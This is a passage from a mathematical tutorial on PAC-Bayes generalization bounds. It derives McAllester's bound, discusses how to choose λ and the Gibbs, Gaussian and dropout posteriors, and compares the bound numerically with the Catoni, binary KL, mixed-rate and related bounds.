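Only this step introduces a failure probability. The remaining steps assume a sample for which Z ≤ 1/δ, and they hold with certainty for any such sample. Because the definition of Z does not involve Q, the rest of the proof covers all posteriors without increasing the failure probability.

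Z depends on γ, and hence on λ, so the learner must fix λ in advance. Van Erven explains that the Occam bound avoids this restriction because its proof can use a different parameter value for each rule. A rule's best value depends on its distribution of losses and its prior weight, but not on the sample. A posterior Q mixes rules with different best values. If the proof used each rule's own value, it would weight their losses differently inside the average over Q, leaving no common factor to divide out.

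Maurer's proof of the binary KL bound has the same structure, and he calls Markov's inequality its loosest step. The looseness appears even for a single fixed rule. If the rule makes 3 errors in 100 examples and δ = 0.05, the exact binomial calculation limits the true error to 0.076, while Markov's inequality with the best γ limits it to 0.091. Foong and colleagues point out that no choice of convex function in their general theorem recovers the exact binomial limit.

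### Step 4: change of measure

Step 3 controls an average over the prior, but the learner draws rules from the posterior. The change-of-measure lemma connects the two. For any function f of the rules and any Q,

E_Q[ f(h) ] ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln E_P[ e^f(h) ].

If the divergence is infinite, there is nothing to prove. Otherwise, rewrite the average over P as an average over Q by weighting each rule with P(h)/Q(h):

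E_P[ e^f(h) ] ≥ E_Q[ (P(h)/Q(h))·e^f(h) ].

The left side can be larger only because P may give weight to rules that have none under Q. Now take logarithms. The logarithm is concave, so by Jensen's inequality the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms:

ln E_P[ e^f(h) ] ≥ E_Q[ f(h) + ln(P(h)/Q(h)) ] = E_Q[ f(h) ] − KL(Q‖P).

Rearranging gives the lemma. With f(h) = N·D_γ(L̂(h), L(h)), the average on the right-hand side of the lemma is Z, which is at most 1/δ. Hence

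E_Q[ N·D_γ(L̂(h), L(h)) ] ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ).

The lemma replaces the union bound. If Q puts all its weight on one rule h, the divergence is ln(1/P(h)) and the lemma reduces to P(h)·e^f(h) ≤ E_P[e^f], which is true because the left side is one term of the sum on the right, and no term in that sum is negative.

The lemma itself needs no assumption about the data, the loss or the way the learner chose Q. Catoni gives the exact amount that the inequality loses. Let P_f be the distribution proportional to P(h)·e^f(h). Then

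ln E_P[ e^f(h) ] = E_Q[ f(h) ] − KL(Q‖P) + KL(Q‖P_f).

The two sides of the lemma differ by KL(Q‖P_f), which is zero only when Q equals P_f. In the four-rule example from the first section, the prior P is uniform and the posterior Q gives weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. If f takes the values ln 2, 0, −ln 2 and −ln 2, then E_P[e^f] is 1 and E_Q[f] is 0.173, which equals KL(Q‖P), so the two sides are equal. If f is instead 1 on rule A and 0 elsewhere, the left side is 0.5 and the right side is 0.531.

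P_f gives more weight to rules with a low training loss and a high true loss, so the inequality is tightest for a posterior that gives the most weight to the rules that overfit most. A real learner has only the training losses and cannot select rules for their high true loss, so this step usually leaves some slack. The slack depends on the unknown true losses, so the learner cannot subtract it from the bound.

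### Step 5: joint convexity

The last inequality limits the average of D_γ over rules, but the theorem concerns D_γ at the average losses L̂(Q) and L(Q). D_γ is a straight line in q plus a convex function of p, so it is jointly convex. By Jensen's inequality, its value at the averages is at most its average value:

D_γ( L̂(Q), L(Q) ) ≤ E_Q[ D_γ(L̂(h), L(h)) ] ≤ c,

where c = (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))/N is the complexity term.

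This step needs no new assumption. Differences in training loss among the rules don't loosen the inequality, because D_γ is linear in q, but differences in true loss do. Suppose half the rules drawn from Q have true loss 0 and half have true loss 0.2. At λ = 1, the part of D_γ that depends on the true loss averages 0.0676 over the rules, compared with 0.0653 when it is computed at the average true loss of 0.1. The two sides of the inequality are equal when all the rules have the same true loss.

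### Step 6: solve for the true loss

The final lemma turns the limit on D_γ into a limit on the true loss. Let λ be larger than 1/2. If D_γ(q, p) ≤ c with γ = −1/λ, then

p ≤ (q + λc) / (1 − 1/(2λ)).

The tutorial's statement of this lemma reverses the arguments of D_γ, which makes it false, though the tutorial's proof uses the order given here. For example, if λ = 1, q = 0, p = 1 and c = 0, the reversed D_γ is −1, which satisfies the condition, but the conclusion would be 1 ≤ 0. Foong and colleagues state the lemma correctly, writing β for 1/λ.

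For the proof, write out the condition D_γ(q, p) ≤ c:

−q/λ − ln( 1 − p(1 − e^(−1/λ)) ) ≤ c.

Moving q/λ to the right, taking exponentials and solving for p gives

p ≤ ( 1 − e^(−(q/λ + c)) ) / ( 1 − e^(−1/λ) ).

Two inequalities from the Taylor series of the exponential simplify the fraction. In the numerator, e^(−x) ≥ 1 − x with x = q/λ + c shows that the numerator is at most q/λ + c. In the denominator, e^(−x) ≤ 1 − x + x²/2 with x = 1/λ shows that

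1 − e^(−1/λ) ≥ 1/λ − 1/(2λ²) = (1/λ)(1 − 1/(2λ)).

The right side is positive because λ is greater than 1/2. Multiplying both bounds by λ and dividing the upper bound on the numerator by the lower bound on the denominator proves the lemma. Substituting L̂(Q) for q and L(Q) for p gives the theorem.

The two Taylor inequalities serve only to simplify the formula. The fraction before they are applied is Catoni's bound, which is smaller for the same λ and sample. The first inequality loosens the bound little when q/λ + c is small, and the second loosens it little when λ is large.

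### A shorter route through the second moment

Two lemmas from van Erven's tutorial combine into a shorter proof, which makes the role of the variance easier to see. For each rule, define

M(h) = −λ ln E[ e^(−X/λ) ],

where X is again the loss of the rule on a random example. By this definition and the independence of the examples, the average over samples of exp( (N/λ)(M(h) − L̂(h)) ) is exactly 1. Steps 2 to 4 then apply without change and give, with probability at least 1 − δ and for all Q,

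E_Q[ M(h) ] ≤ L̂(Q) + λc.

It remains to compare M(h) with the true loss. For a loss that is never negative, van Erven proves

L(h) ≤ M(h) + E[X²]/(2λ).

His argument uses −ln y ≥ 1 − y and the same quadratic bound on the exponential as in Step 6. Since X² is at most X, the quadratic term is at most L(h)/(2λ), so (1 − 1/(2λ))·L(h) ≤ M(h). Averaging over Q and dividing by 1 − 1/(2λ) gives the theorem again.

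This version of the proof uses the upper limit on the loss only to get X² ≤ X, which also kept the variance below L(1 − L) in the Occam proof. The term L(h)/(2λ) also matches the one that came from splitting the square root. Replacing X² with X changes nothing for error rates, because X² equals X. If the loss always equals 0.3, the average of X² is 0.09, but the bound uses 0.3 in its place.

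## Choosing λ and the posterior

The theorem requires λ to be chosen before the sample is drawn, but the best λ depends on the ratio of the training loss to the complexity term, which the learner knows only after training. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Multivariate Linear Regression and Linear Autoencoders* (2025) warns against tuning λ by gradient descent, because λ then becomes a function of the random sample. The learner can still choose λ after training by adding a logarithmic term to c.

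### A grid of values

McAllester lists k values λ₁, …, λ_k in advance and applies the theorem to each with failure probability δ/k. By the union bound, all k inequalities hold together with probability at least 1 − δ, so every posterior Q satisfies

L(Q) ≤ min over i of [ L̂(Q) + (λᵢ L_max / N) · (KL(Q‖P) + ln(k/δ)) ] / (1 − 1/(2λᵢ)).

Choosing λ from a grid of k values adds ln k to the numerator of c. In the running example, with a training loss of 0.03, N = 10,000 and a numerator of 100, a grid of six values (1, 1.5, 2, 3, 5 and 10) adds about 1.8 to the numerator. The smallest bound is then 0.0671, at λ = 2, compared with 0.0665 if the best λ had been guessed in advance.

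A coarse grid is enough because the bound is nearly flat around its minimum. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Bandit Problems* (2022) describes geometric grids, in which each value is a fixed multiple of the one before. The number of values then grows with the logarithm of the range. With a ratio of 1.5, a grid that starts at 1 needs 7 values to pass 10 and 19 to pass 1,000. The longer grid adds only about one nat more to the numerator than the shorter one.

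The method is now routine. The lecture notes *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) give it as an exercise, and *PAC-Bayesian Controller Learning for Nonlinear Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) uses it to choose a distribution over controllers.

### A bound for every λ at once

Thiemann, Igel and colleagues (2016), in *A Strongly Quasiconvex PAC-Bayesian Bound*, avoid the grid. Their parameter is the inverse of McAllester's, and its range from 0 to 2 corresponds to λ > 1/2. In McAllester's notation, for losses between 0 and 1, their theorem gives, with probability at least 1 − δ, for all Q and all λ > 1/2 at once,

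L(Q) ≤ [ L̂(Q) + (λ/N) · (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√N/δ)) ] / (1 − 1/(2λ)).

The proof starts from the same weakened form of the binary KL bound that Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues use. It then splits the square root as in the proof of the Occam bound, so here too the learner may choose λ from the data.

The uniform bound again adds ln(2√N). A grid would add as much only if it had 2√N values, or 200 for N = 10,000. In the running example the best bound is therefore the same 0.0678 as before, slightly worse than with the six-value grid. The uniform bound is more convenient, though, because the learner can use the formula for λ* directly. Thiemann and colleagues also evaluate the binary KL bound on the final posterior, which gives a slightly smaller number without lowering the confidence level any further.

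Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues prove a version of Catoni's bound that is also uniform in λ. *PAC-Bayesian Reward-Certified Outcome Weighted Learning* (2026) uses a bound of this type to set its parameter from the data.

### The posterior that minimises the bound

For a fixed λ, neither 1/(1 − 1/(2λ)) nor ln(1/δ) depends on Q. With L_max = 1, the best posterior is therefore the one that minimises L̂(Q) + (λ/N)·KL(Q‖P). The minimiser follows from the exact form of the change of measure, which Alquier credits to Kullback for finite sets of rules and to the mathematicians Monroe Donsker and Srinivasa Varadhan in general. Applied to f(h) = −N·L̂(h)/λ, it rewrites this sum as

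L̂(Q) + (λ/N)·KL(Q‖P) = (λ/N)·KL(Q‖Q_λ) − (λ/N)·ln Z_λ,

where

Q_λ(h) = P(h)·e^(−N·L̂(h)/λ) / Z_λ and Z_λ = E_P[ e^(−N·L̂(h)/λ) ].

Only the first term on the right depends on Q. It is never negative and is zero only when Q equals Q_λ, so Q_λ, called the Gibbs posterior, is the unique minimiser. Q_λ depends only on training losses, whereas the corresponding distribution in the theorem's proof depended on the unknown true losses. For a general L_max, the exponent is −N·L̂(h)/(λL_max), and McAllester stresses that the choice of L_max strongly influences the posterior.

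When the loss is the error rate, N·L̂(h) is the number of mistakes that h makes on the sample. Each additional mistake multiplies h's weight by e^(−1/λ), which is 0.37 at λ = 1, 0.61 at λ = 2 and 0.90 at λ = 10.

Suppose three rules A, B and C make 10, 12 and 20 mistakes on 100 examples, and the prior gives each a weight of 1/3. At λ = 2, B has e^(−1) = 0.368 times the weight of A, and C has e^(−5) = 0.007 times the weight of A. Dividing by the sum, 1.375, gives posterior weights of 0.727, 0.268 and 0.005. The next table repeats the calculation for other values of λ, with δ = 0.05 and each λ treated as fixed in advance.

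| λ | Weight of A | Weight of B | Weight of C | Training loss | KL divergence | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.881 | 0.119 | 0.000 | 0.102 | 0.733 | 0.279 |
| 2 | 0.727 | 0.268 | 0.005 | 0.106 | 0.488 | 0.234 |
| 3 | 0.646 | 0.331 | 0.023 | 0.109 | 0.363 | 0.252 |
| 10 | 0.457 | 0.374 | 0.168 | 0.124 | 0.073 | 0.454 |

At λ = 2, putting all the weight on A would give a bound of 0.243, and keeping the prior would give 0.267. The Gibbs posterior gives a smaller bound than either, because moving some weight from A to B raises the training loss very little and cuts the divergence by more than half.

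If the four values in the table form a grid, ln 4 is added to the numerator and the smallest bound is 0.271, still at λ = 2. The uniform bound gives 0.304 at its best λ. With only 100 examples, allowing for the choice of λ makes the bound noticeably looser.

McAllester's formula for choosing λ from the grid mistakenly omits the factor 1/(1 − 1/(2λ)). It selects the λ with the smallest L̂(Q_λ) + (λ/N)·KL(Q_λ‖P). Without the missing factor, the minimum over posteriors cannot fall as λ grows, so the formula favours the smallest λ on the grid. In the example it picks λ = 1, which gives a bound of 0.307 instead of 0.271. The learner should instead choose the λ with the smallest complete bound.

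### λ as part of the learning method

A poor λ loosens the bound, and it also harms the predictor if the posterior is a Gibbs posterior, which changes with λ. Alquier draws this distinction and warns that, if the bound is loose, the λ that minimises it will probably perform poorly in practice. Thiemann and colleagues report that most PAC-Bayes work instead tunes the trade-off by cross-validation, which means training on part of the data, testing on the rest and repeating with different splits.

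One way to choose λ and the posterior Q is to minimise the bound by alternately computing the Gibbs posterior for the current λ and λ* for the current posterior. Neither step can increase the bound. However, the bound is not convex in Q and λ jointly, so the procedure may stop at a local minimum that is not the global one. This can happen with 200 examples and about 2.7 million rules, where one rule has a training loss of zero and all the others have a training loss of 0.1. The procedure provably finds the global minimum if few enough rules have middling training losses.

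Their experiments used eight data sets with 150 to 2,000 training examples each. For each data set, they trained many weak support vector machines (classifiers that separate two classes by a wide margin) on small random subsets and measured each machine's errors on the remaining examples. They then weighted the machines by minimising the bound. The weighted vote roughly matched the accuracy of a single support vector machine tuned by cross-validation on all the data, with much less computation. After substituting the Gibbs posterior, they found that the bound was convex in their parameter in every experiment. These results concern finite collections of classifiers, for which the normalising constant Z_λ is a short sum.

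### Gaussian posteriors

For rules with real-valued weights, Z_λ is an integral over all weights, which is usually too hard to compute. Alquier describes a common substitute, which is to restrict Q to Gaussian distributions and minimise the bound over their means and variances.

McAllester fixes the variances and moves only the centre. The prior P draws each of d weights from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the posterior Q_Θ adds the same noise to a learned weight vector Θ. At a weight vector ω, the logarithm of the posterior density over the prior density is Θ·ω − ‖Θ‖²/2. The average of ω under Q_Θ is Θ, so

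KL(Q_Θ‖P) = ‖Θ‖²/2.

The number of weights does not appear in the bound. For a fixed λ, the learner minimises L̂(Q_Θ) + λ‖Θ‖²/(2N), which is the training loss of the noisy rule plus the usual L₂ penalty on large weights, also called weight decay. The theorem links the strength of weight decay to λ.

McAllester applies this to rules that depend only on the direction of the weight vector, such as linear classifiers. Lengthening Θ leaves such a rule's predictions unchanged but makes the noise relatively smaller. Suppose a unit vector u classifies all 10,000 training inputs correctly, and the cosine of the angle between u and each feature vector is 0.1 for positive examples and −0.1 for negative ones. If Θ = s·u, the noisy classifier errs on each input with the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds 0.1s.

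| Length s | Training loss | KL divergence | Bound at λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.067 | 112.5 | 0.120 |
| 20 | 0.023 | 200 | 0.084 |
| 30 | 0.001 | 450 | 0.123 |

Noise causes too many errors at s = 15, and the divergence is too large at s = 30. McAllester notes that in practice people use the rule Θ itself at test time, which the theorem does not directly cover. But for a two-class linear classifier, Θ gives the same answer as a vote weighted by Q_Θ, so its error rate is at most 2L(Q_Θ).

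The dimension cancels only because the prior and the posterior have the same variance. If their standard deviations are σ and s, Alquier's general formula is

KL = ‖Θ‖²/(2σ²) + (d/2)·( s²/σ² + ln(σ²/s²) − 1 ).

If s is a tenth of σ, each weight adds 1.8 nats even when the centre stays at zero, so a million weights add 1.8 million nats.

### Dropout

In McAllester's dropout bound, the posterior sets each weight to zero with probability α and otherwise draws it from a normal distribution centred on its learned value, with variance 1. The prior uses the same α but centres the surviving weights on zero. The pattern of zeros has the same probability under both distributions, so it cancels in the ratio of densities. Each coordinate contributes to the divergence only when it survives, which happens with probability 1 − α. Hence

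KL = (1 − α)·‖Θ‖²/2.

For a Θ of length 20, dropout with α = 1/2 reduces the divergence from 200 to 100 nats. With N = 10,000 and λ = 2, this lowers λc by 0.02, so dropout improves the bound only if removing half the weights raises the training loss by less than 0.02. A large training loss must be a risk when α is close to 1, since nearly all the weights are then removed, although the tutorial predicts it when α is very small. The learner must fix α before seeing the sample or accept a looser bound that covers a grid of rates.

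### How large λ should be

McAllester advises that λ need not exceed about 10. For any λ above a cap λ_max, the bound is at least L̂ + λ_max·c, because its denominator is less than 1. At the cap, the bound is (L̂ + λ_max·c)/(1 − 1/(2λ_max)). The cap therefore increases the best bound by a factor of at most 1/(1 − 1/(2λ_max)). For a cap of 10, this factor is 20/19, an increase of about 5%.

Zhu, Ohannessian and Srebro (2026), in *Overfitting and Generalizing with (PAC) Bayesian Prediction in Noisy Binary Classification*, reach what looks like the opposite conclusion. They study a closely related rule, which chooses Q to minimise

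N·H(L̂(Q)) + μ·KL(Q‖P), where H(q) = −q·log₂ q − (1 − q)·log₂(1 − q),

subject to a training loss of at most 1/2. H is the binary entropy, and this rule measures the divergence in bits. They call the parameter λ, but it is not McAllester's, so it appears here as μ. They compare the rule's true loss with L*, the true loss of some reference posterior at a bounded divergence from the prior.

They prove that, for any fixed μ and any L* strictly between 0 and 1/2, there are problems on which the rule's error stays above L* however large the sample. Their formula also gives the exact worst-case limit, which for L* = 10% is 27.8% at μ = 1, 16.6% at μ = 2 and 12.2% at μ = 5. Below μ = 1, the rule can end up no better than guessing, and at μ = 0.5 this happens once L* reaches about 11%.

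The hard problems come from *Quantifying Overfitting along the Regularization Path for Two-Part-Code MDL in Supervised Classification* (Zhu and Srebro, 2025), which studies learners that choose a single rule from a countable set. Each rule reads one bit of the input and predicts that the label equals it. One good rule has a prior weight of 1/10 and an error rate of, say, 10%. Infinitely many bad rules each have an error rate of 25%, and the prior weight of bad rule number i falls slightly faster than 1/i. A bad rule fits all N labels by luck with probability (3/4)^N, so the first such rule appears at around number (4/3)^N. At μ = 1, its penalty is about log₂(4/3) = 0.415 bits per example, while encoding the good rule's mistakes takes H(0.1) = 0.469 bits per example. Both totals grow in proportion to N, so the learner still chooses a bad rule when it has more data.

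Label noise alone does not produce this failure. As Peter Grünwald and John Langford noted in 2004, μ = 1 eventually reaches the best error if the labels are the good rule's predictions, each flipped independently at a fixed rate. In the hard problems, the other input bits carry information about the label that the good rule misses. Zhu and colleagues also show that μ = 1 corresponds to a Bayesian posterior with a noise rate estimated from the data. This form of Bayesian prediction can therefore overfit permanently when its model of the labels is wrong.

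To guarantee that the error approaches L*, μ must grow with the sample. Up to constants and a term that does not depend on μ, their limit on the excess error is

1/μ + μ·(KL(Q*‖P) + log N)/N,

where Q* is the reference posterior. The best choice is μ = √(N/(KL(Q*‖P) + log N)), and the excess then shrinks roughly as 1/√N. A μ that grows too fast causes underfitting. If μ grows faster than N, the data barely move the posterior away from the prior. With prior weights of 0.1 on a rule with a 10% error rate and 0.9 on a rule with a 50% error rate, the randomised predictor's error then tends to 46%.

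The entropy makes a direct comparison with McAllester's λ impossible, but the two parameters are related. The solution of the entropy rule is also a Gibbs posterior, and matching the exponents gives

λ = μ / ln((1 − q)/q),

where q is the training loss of the solution. At a training loss near 10%, λ = 10 corresponds to μ ≈ 22. For L* = 10%, the worst-case limit at μ = 22 is about 10.5%, almost the same as 20/19 of 10%.

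McAllester's theorem also allows an excess of this size. The Gibbs posterior minimises the bound, so its bound is no larger than that of Q*. For a fixed λ, the bound for Q* tends to L*/(1 − 1/(2λ)) as N grows, which is 20/19 of L* at λ = 10. The two statements are compatible because McAllester treats an excess of up to 5% as negligible, while Zhu and colleagues ask when the excess disappears. Zhu and colleagues leave open exactly how the linear rule behaves.

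The optimal λ in McAllester's formula also grows with N. When c is small compared with the training loss, λ* is approximately √(L̂/(2c)), which grows as √N for a fixed divergence. In the running example with 100 million examples, λ* is about 123 and the bound is 0.0302, compared with 0.0316 at λ = 10. With that much data, extending a geometric grid to 1,000 adds about one nat to the complexity term and avoids most of the 5% increase in the bound at λ = 10.

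## Sharper forms of the same bound

McAllester's theorem is a simplified form of Catoni's bound, which is smaller for the same sample, prior and λ. The binary KL bound of Langford and Seeger gives almost the same value without a λ. All losses lie between 0 and 1. The running example still has 10,000 examples, a training loss of 0.03 and c = 0.01.

### Catoni's bound

The proof reached the inequality D_γ(L̂(Q), L(Q)) ≤ c with γ = −1/λ. Solving it for the true loss gives Catoni's bound. For any λ > 0 fixed in advance, with probability at least 1 − δ, every posterior Q satisfies

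L(Q) ≤ (1 − e^(−(L̂(Q)/λ + c))) / (1 − e^(−1/λ)).

In the last step of his proof, McAllester simplifies both the numerator and the denominator. Simplifying only the numerator, to L̂/λ + c, gives a bound between Catoni's and McAllester's:

L(Q) ≤ (L̂(Q)/λ + c) / (1 − e^(−1/λ)).

Yang and colleagues quote Catoni's theorem in this linear form, writing C for 1/λ. In the running example the three versions compare as follows.

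| λ | Catoni | Linear | McAllester |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.072 | 0.074 | 0.216 |
| 1 | 0.0620 | 0.0633 | 0.080 |
| 1.5 | 0.0607 | 0.0617 | 0.0675 |
| 2 | 0.0627 | 0.0635 | 0.0667 |
| 3 | 0.070 | 0.071 | 0.072 |
| 10 | 0.136 | 0.137 | 0.137 |

For small λ, almost all of the difference comes from the denominator. A poor guess of λ therefore does less to loosen Catoni's bound, which varies only between 0.0606 and 0.0627 for λ from 1 to 2. The best λ also falls from 1.82 to 1.36.

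A learner who has already used McAllester's formula can switch to Catoni's at the same confidence level, because both bounds hold on the same samples. The learner can also keep the same posterior, since for a fixed λ all three versions increase with L̂/λ + c and are therefore minimised by the same Gibbs posterior. In the earlier example with three rules and 100 test cases, Catoni's formula lowers the bound for the Gibbs posterior at λ = 2 from 0.234 to 0.214.

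### The binary KL bound and its inversion

The binary KL bound comes from the same proof with the binary divergence kl in place of D_γ. With probability at least 1 − δ, every posterior Q satisfies

kl( L̂(Q), L(Q) ) ≤ c′, where c′ = ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ) + ln(2√N) ) / N.

The term ln(2√N) comes from the exponential moment of kl. For error rates, Maurer finds that this moment depends on N but not on the rule's true loss. It is at most about √(πN/2) + 2, or 127 for N = 10,000. He rounds this up to 2√N for N ≥ 8, and Germain and colleagues (2015), in *Risk Bounds for the Majority Vote*, extend the range to smaller samples. Maurer improved a version with ln(2N) in the numerator and N − 1 in the denominator. With 10,000 examples, his change reduces the failure probability for the same bound from 1/100 to below 1/10,000.

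The inequality limits a divergence, so the learner still has to convert it into a limit on the true loss. The limit is the inverse

kl⁻¹(q, c) = the largest p for which kl(q, p) ≤ c,

evaluated at q = L̂(Q) and c = c′. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, know of no simple formula for it, but the computation is easy. As p rises from q to 1, kl(q, p) rises from zero to infinity and so crosses the level c exactly once. *A General Framework for the Practical Disintegration of PAC-Bayesian Bounds* (2021) finds the crossing by bisection, which repeatedly halves the interval that contains it. Twenty halvings locate it to within one part in a million.

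Dziugaite and Roy use Newton's method, which is faster. Each step replaces p with

p − ( kl(q, p) − c ) · p(1 − p)/(p − q).

With q = 0.03, c = 0.01 and a starting value of 0.0645, the first step gives 0.0607 and the second 0.0606. Because kl is convex in p, if the starting value is above the crossing, every later value is too (apart from rounding), so stopping early gives a valid but slightly loose bound.

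Replacing kl with a lower bound that one can solve by hand gives an explicit formula. For instance, Alquier recovers a square-root bound from Pinsker's inequality, kl(q, p) ≥ 2(p − q)². Unlike these formulas, the exact inverse of kl never exceeds 1.

### Why the two bounds are equivalent

Because kl is the largest value of D_γ over all γ, a limit on kl limits D_γ for every γ at once, and each of these limits gives one of Catoni's bounds. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues use this to show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, all posteriors Q and all λ > 0 satisfy

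L(Q) ≤ (1 − e^(−(L̂(Q)/λ + c′))) / (1 − e^(−1/λ)).

The only change from Catoni's theorem is that c′ replaces c. The argument also runs backwards, so the smallest of these bounds over λ equals kl⁻¹(L̂, c′). If q is the training loss and p is the inverse, the minimising λ satisfies

1/λ = ln( p(1 − q) / (q(1 − p)) ).

Foong and colleagues credit Germain and colleagues with noticing in 2009 that minimising Catoni's bound over λ gives the binary KL expression. The 2024 paper turns this observation into a theorem about all λ. It concludes that any posterior that minimises the binary KL bound must be a Gibbs posterior with a λ that depends on the data, which is not apparent from the bound's original form.

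A learner can thus account for the choice of λ in two ways. In the running example, the term ln(2√N) in the binary KL bound raises the result from 0.0606 to 0.0616. Catoni's bound on the earlier grid of six values adds only ln 6 and gives 0.0611. The grid gives a slightly smaller bound here because one of its values, 1.5, happens to be close to the best λ.

Neither method can be improved much within this style of proof. Foong and colleagues consider every bound obtained by replacing D_γ with a convex function. For any given training loss and divergence, none is smaller than Catoni's bound at its best λ, which is 0.0606 in the example. It is an open problem whether a valid bound can always attain that value, because the best λ depends on the sample. Langford asked in 2002 whether the logarithmic term could be removed. Maurer notes that some bounds remove it by multiplying KL(Q‖P) by a constant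 above 1, but this loosens the bound when the divergence grows faster than ln N.

The logarithmic term matters more in small samples. Foong and colleagues trained learning methods to minimise several bounds on artificial classification tasks with as few as 30 examples each. The binary KL bound was the loosest of the PAC-Bayes bounds. Catoni's bound almost matched the theoretical limit, but the researchers had tuned its parameter on 80,000 similar tasks, which a learner with one data set cannot do.

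### The linear form and the mixed-rate bound

The linear form also holds for all λ at once if c′ replaces c. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues parametrise it by the factor on the complexity term, g = 1/(1 − e^(−1/λ)). (They write γ for this factor, but γ already stands for −1/λ here.) The bound becomes

L(Q) ≤ g·ln( g/(g − 1) )·L̂(Q) + g·c′, for all g > 1.

The linear form has smaller factors than McAllester's bound. If both bounds multiply the complexity term by 2, McAllester's multiplies the training loss by 2, while the linear form multiplies it by 2 ln 2, or about 1.39. In the running example with c = 0.01, the linear form's bound is smallest when g is about 1.95, where it equals 0.0616.

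The gap between 0.0616 and 0.0606 comes from the remaining approximation, which replaces 1 − e^(−x) with x, where x = L̂/λ + c. The line x is the curve's tangent at zero. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues close the gap by allowing any tangent to the curve, which adds a second parameter and a constant to the bound. With the best tangent, the formula for the running example is 1.37·L̂ + 1.86·c + 0.001, which equals the binary KL value exactly. They conclude that a linear combination of training loss and complexity describes the binary KL bound. However, the coefficients change with the data, so the formula is a tangent plane to a curved function.

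The best g has no elementary formula, but one further approximation removes g altogether. For x ≥ 1, ln x is at most (x − 1/x)/2. Applying this to x = g/(g − 1) turns the linear form into

L̂ + c′ + L̂/(2(g − 1)) + (g − 1)·c′.

The minimum is at g − 1 = √(L̂/(2c′)), which gives the mixed-rate bound:

L(Q) ≤ L̂(Q) + c′ + √( 2·L̂(Q)·c′ ).

The mixed-rate bound is the closed form of McAllester's bound, L̂ + c + √(c² + 2cL̂), without the c² under the root. With L̂ = 0.03 and c = 0.01 in both, the mixed-rate bound is 0.0645 and McAllester's is 0.0665.

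### Zero training loss

The missing c² matters most when the training loss is zero. McAllester's best bound is then 2c, while the mixed-rate bound is c′.

The factor comes from McAllester's denominator. With x = 1/λ, he replaces 1 − e^(−x) with x − x²/2. The original expression approaches 1 as x grows, but McAllester's reaches a maximum of 1/2 at x = 1 and then falls. Dividing c by at most 1/2 gives at least 2c. Catoni's bound keeps the original denominator, so the learner can bring the bound close to 1 − e^(−c), which is slightly less than c, by choosing a λ close to zero. Such a λ suits a learner who rejects every rule that makes a mistake.

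For the earlier fixed rule that makes no mistakes on 100 examples, Catoni's bound at λ = 0.2 is 0.030, which is half of McAllester's and agrees with the exact limit to three decimal places. The binary KL bound is 0.058. Its extra logarithmic term, ln(2√100), happens to equal ln(1/0.05) and so doubles the complexity. With so little data and no divergence, this term cancels almost all of the improvement over McAllester's bound.

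### The chain of inequalities

Several other bounds are relaxations of the binary KL bound. In *PAC-Bayes with Backprop*, Rivasplata and colleagues (2019) train with the bound obtained by solving the quadratic inequality in √L(Q). It equals Thiemann's bound at the best λ. Ilya Tolstikhin and Yevgeny Seldin published a looser bound in 2013, L̂ + 2c′ + √(2L̂c′), which follows from Rivasplata's by bounding the root of a sum by the sum of the roots.

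For the same complexity term, the order from smallest to largest is

binary KL = best Catoni ≤ best linear ≤ mixed-rate ≤ Thiemann = Rivasplata ≤ Tolstikhin–Seldin.

McAllester's bound at its best λ has the same value as Thiemann's. The square-root bound is also at least as large as the binary KL bound, but it can be larger or smaller than the other two.

In the next table, the first column of numbers uses c = 0.01 for every bound. The second adds each bound's logarithmic term, which is ln 6 for the two bounds with a grid and ln(2√N) for the rest. The third sets the training loss to zero and keeps c = 0.01. The last column divides the bound's slope in c by its slope in the training loss, again for the running example.

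| Bound | Same c | With logarithmic term | Zero training loss | Ratio of slopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square-root | 0.101 | 0.103 | 0.071 | 3.54 |
| Tolstikhin–Seldin | 0.0745 | 0.0762 | 0.020 | 2.29 |
| Thiemann, Rivasplata | 0.0665 | 0.0678 | 0.020 | 1.82 |
| McAllester, grid | 0.0665 | 0.0671 | 0.020 | 1.82 |
| Mixed-rate | 0.0645 | 0.0657 | 0.010 | 1.58 |
| Linear | 0.0616 | 0.0626 | 0.010 | 1.39 |
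| Catoni, grid | 0.0606 | 0.0611 | 0.010 | 1.36 |
| Binary KL | 0.0606 | 0.0616 | 0.010 | 1.36 |

The order of the bounds changes when errors are common. With a training loss of 0.3 and c = 0.01, the binary KL value is 0.367 and the square-root bound is 0.371, while the linear form gives 0.384 and the mixed-rate bound 0.387. The last two treat the variance of the loss as L, which is well above L(1 − L) when L is large. Other bounds use the measured variance instead.

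### When the simple form is good enough

McAllester's form is accurate enough for a rough estimate of the bound. For small c, its best value is twice the binary KL value when the training loss is zero, 1.6 times when the training loss is c/10, and 1.1 times when it is 3c, as in the running example. The mixed-rate formula is better for a quick estimate because it is as easy to work out by hand and never larger for the same complexity term.

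The simple form is convenient in theoretical work because it is linear in the training loss and the divergence. The Gibbs posterior follows in one line, and for a fixed λ there is no logarithmic term to keep track of. The sharper formulas would usually change only the constants. The linear and mixed-rate formulas also make maximum losses other than 1 easier to handle, because they keep their shape once c includes L_max. With Catoni's bound and the binary KL bound, the learner must rescale the losses first. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024), a monograph by Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund, explains this step in detail.

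Thiemann and colleagues avoid minimising the binary KL bound directly because it is not convex in the posterior. Dziugaite and Roy train with the square-root bound because the inverse of the binary KL is almost flat when the complexity term c is large. At a training loss of 0.5 and c = 5, the inverse has a slope in c of about 0.00002, compared with 0.16 for the square-root bound, so gradient descent on the inverse would barely move the posterior towards the prior.

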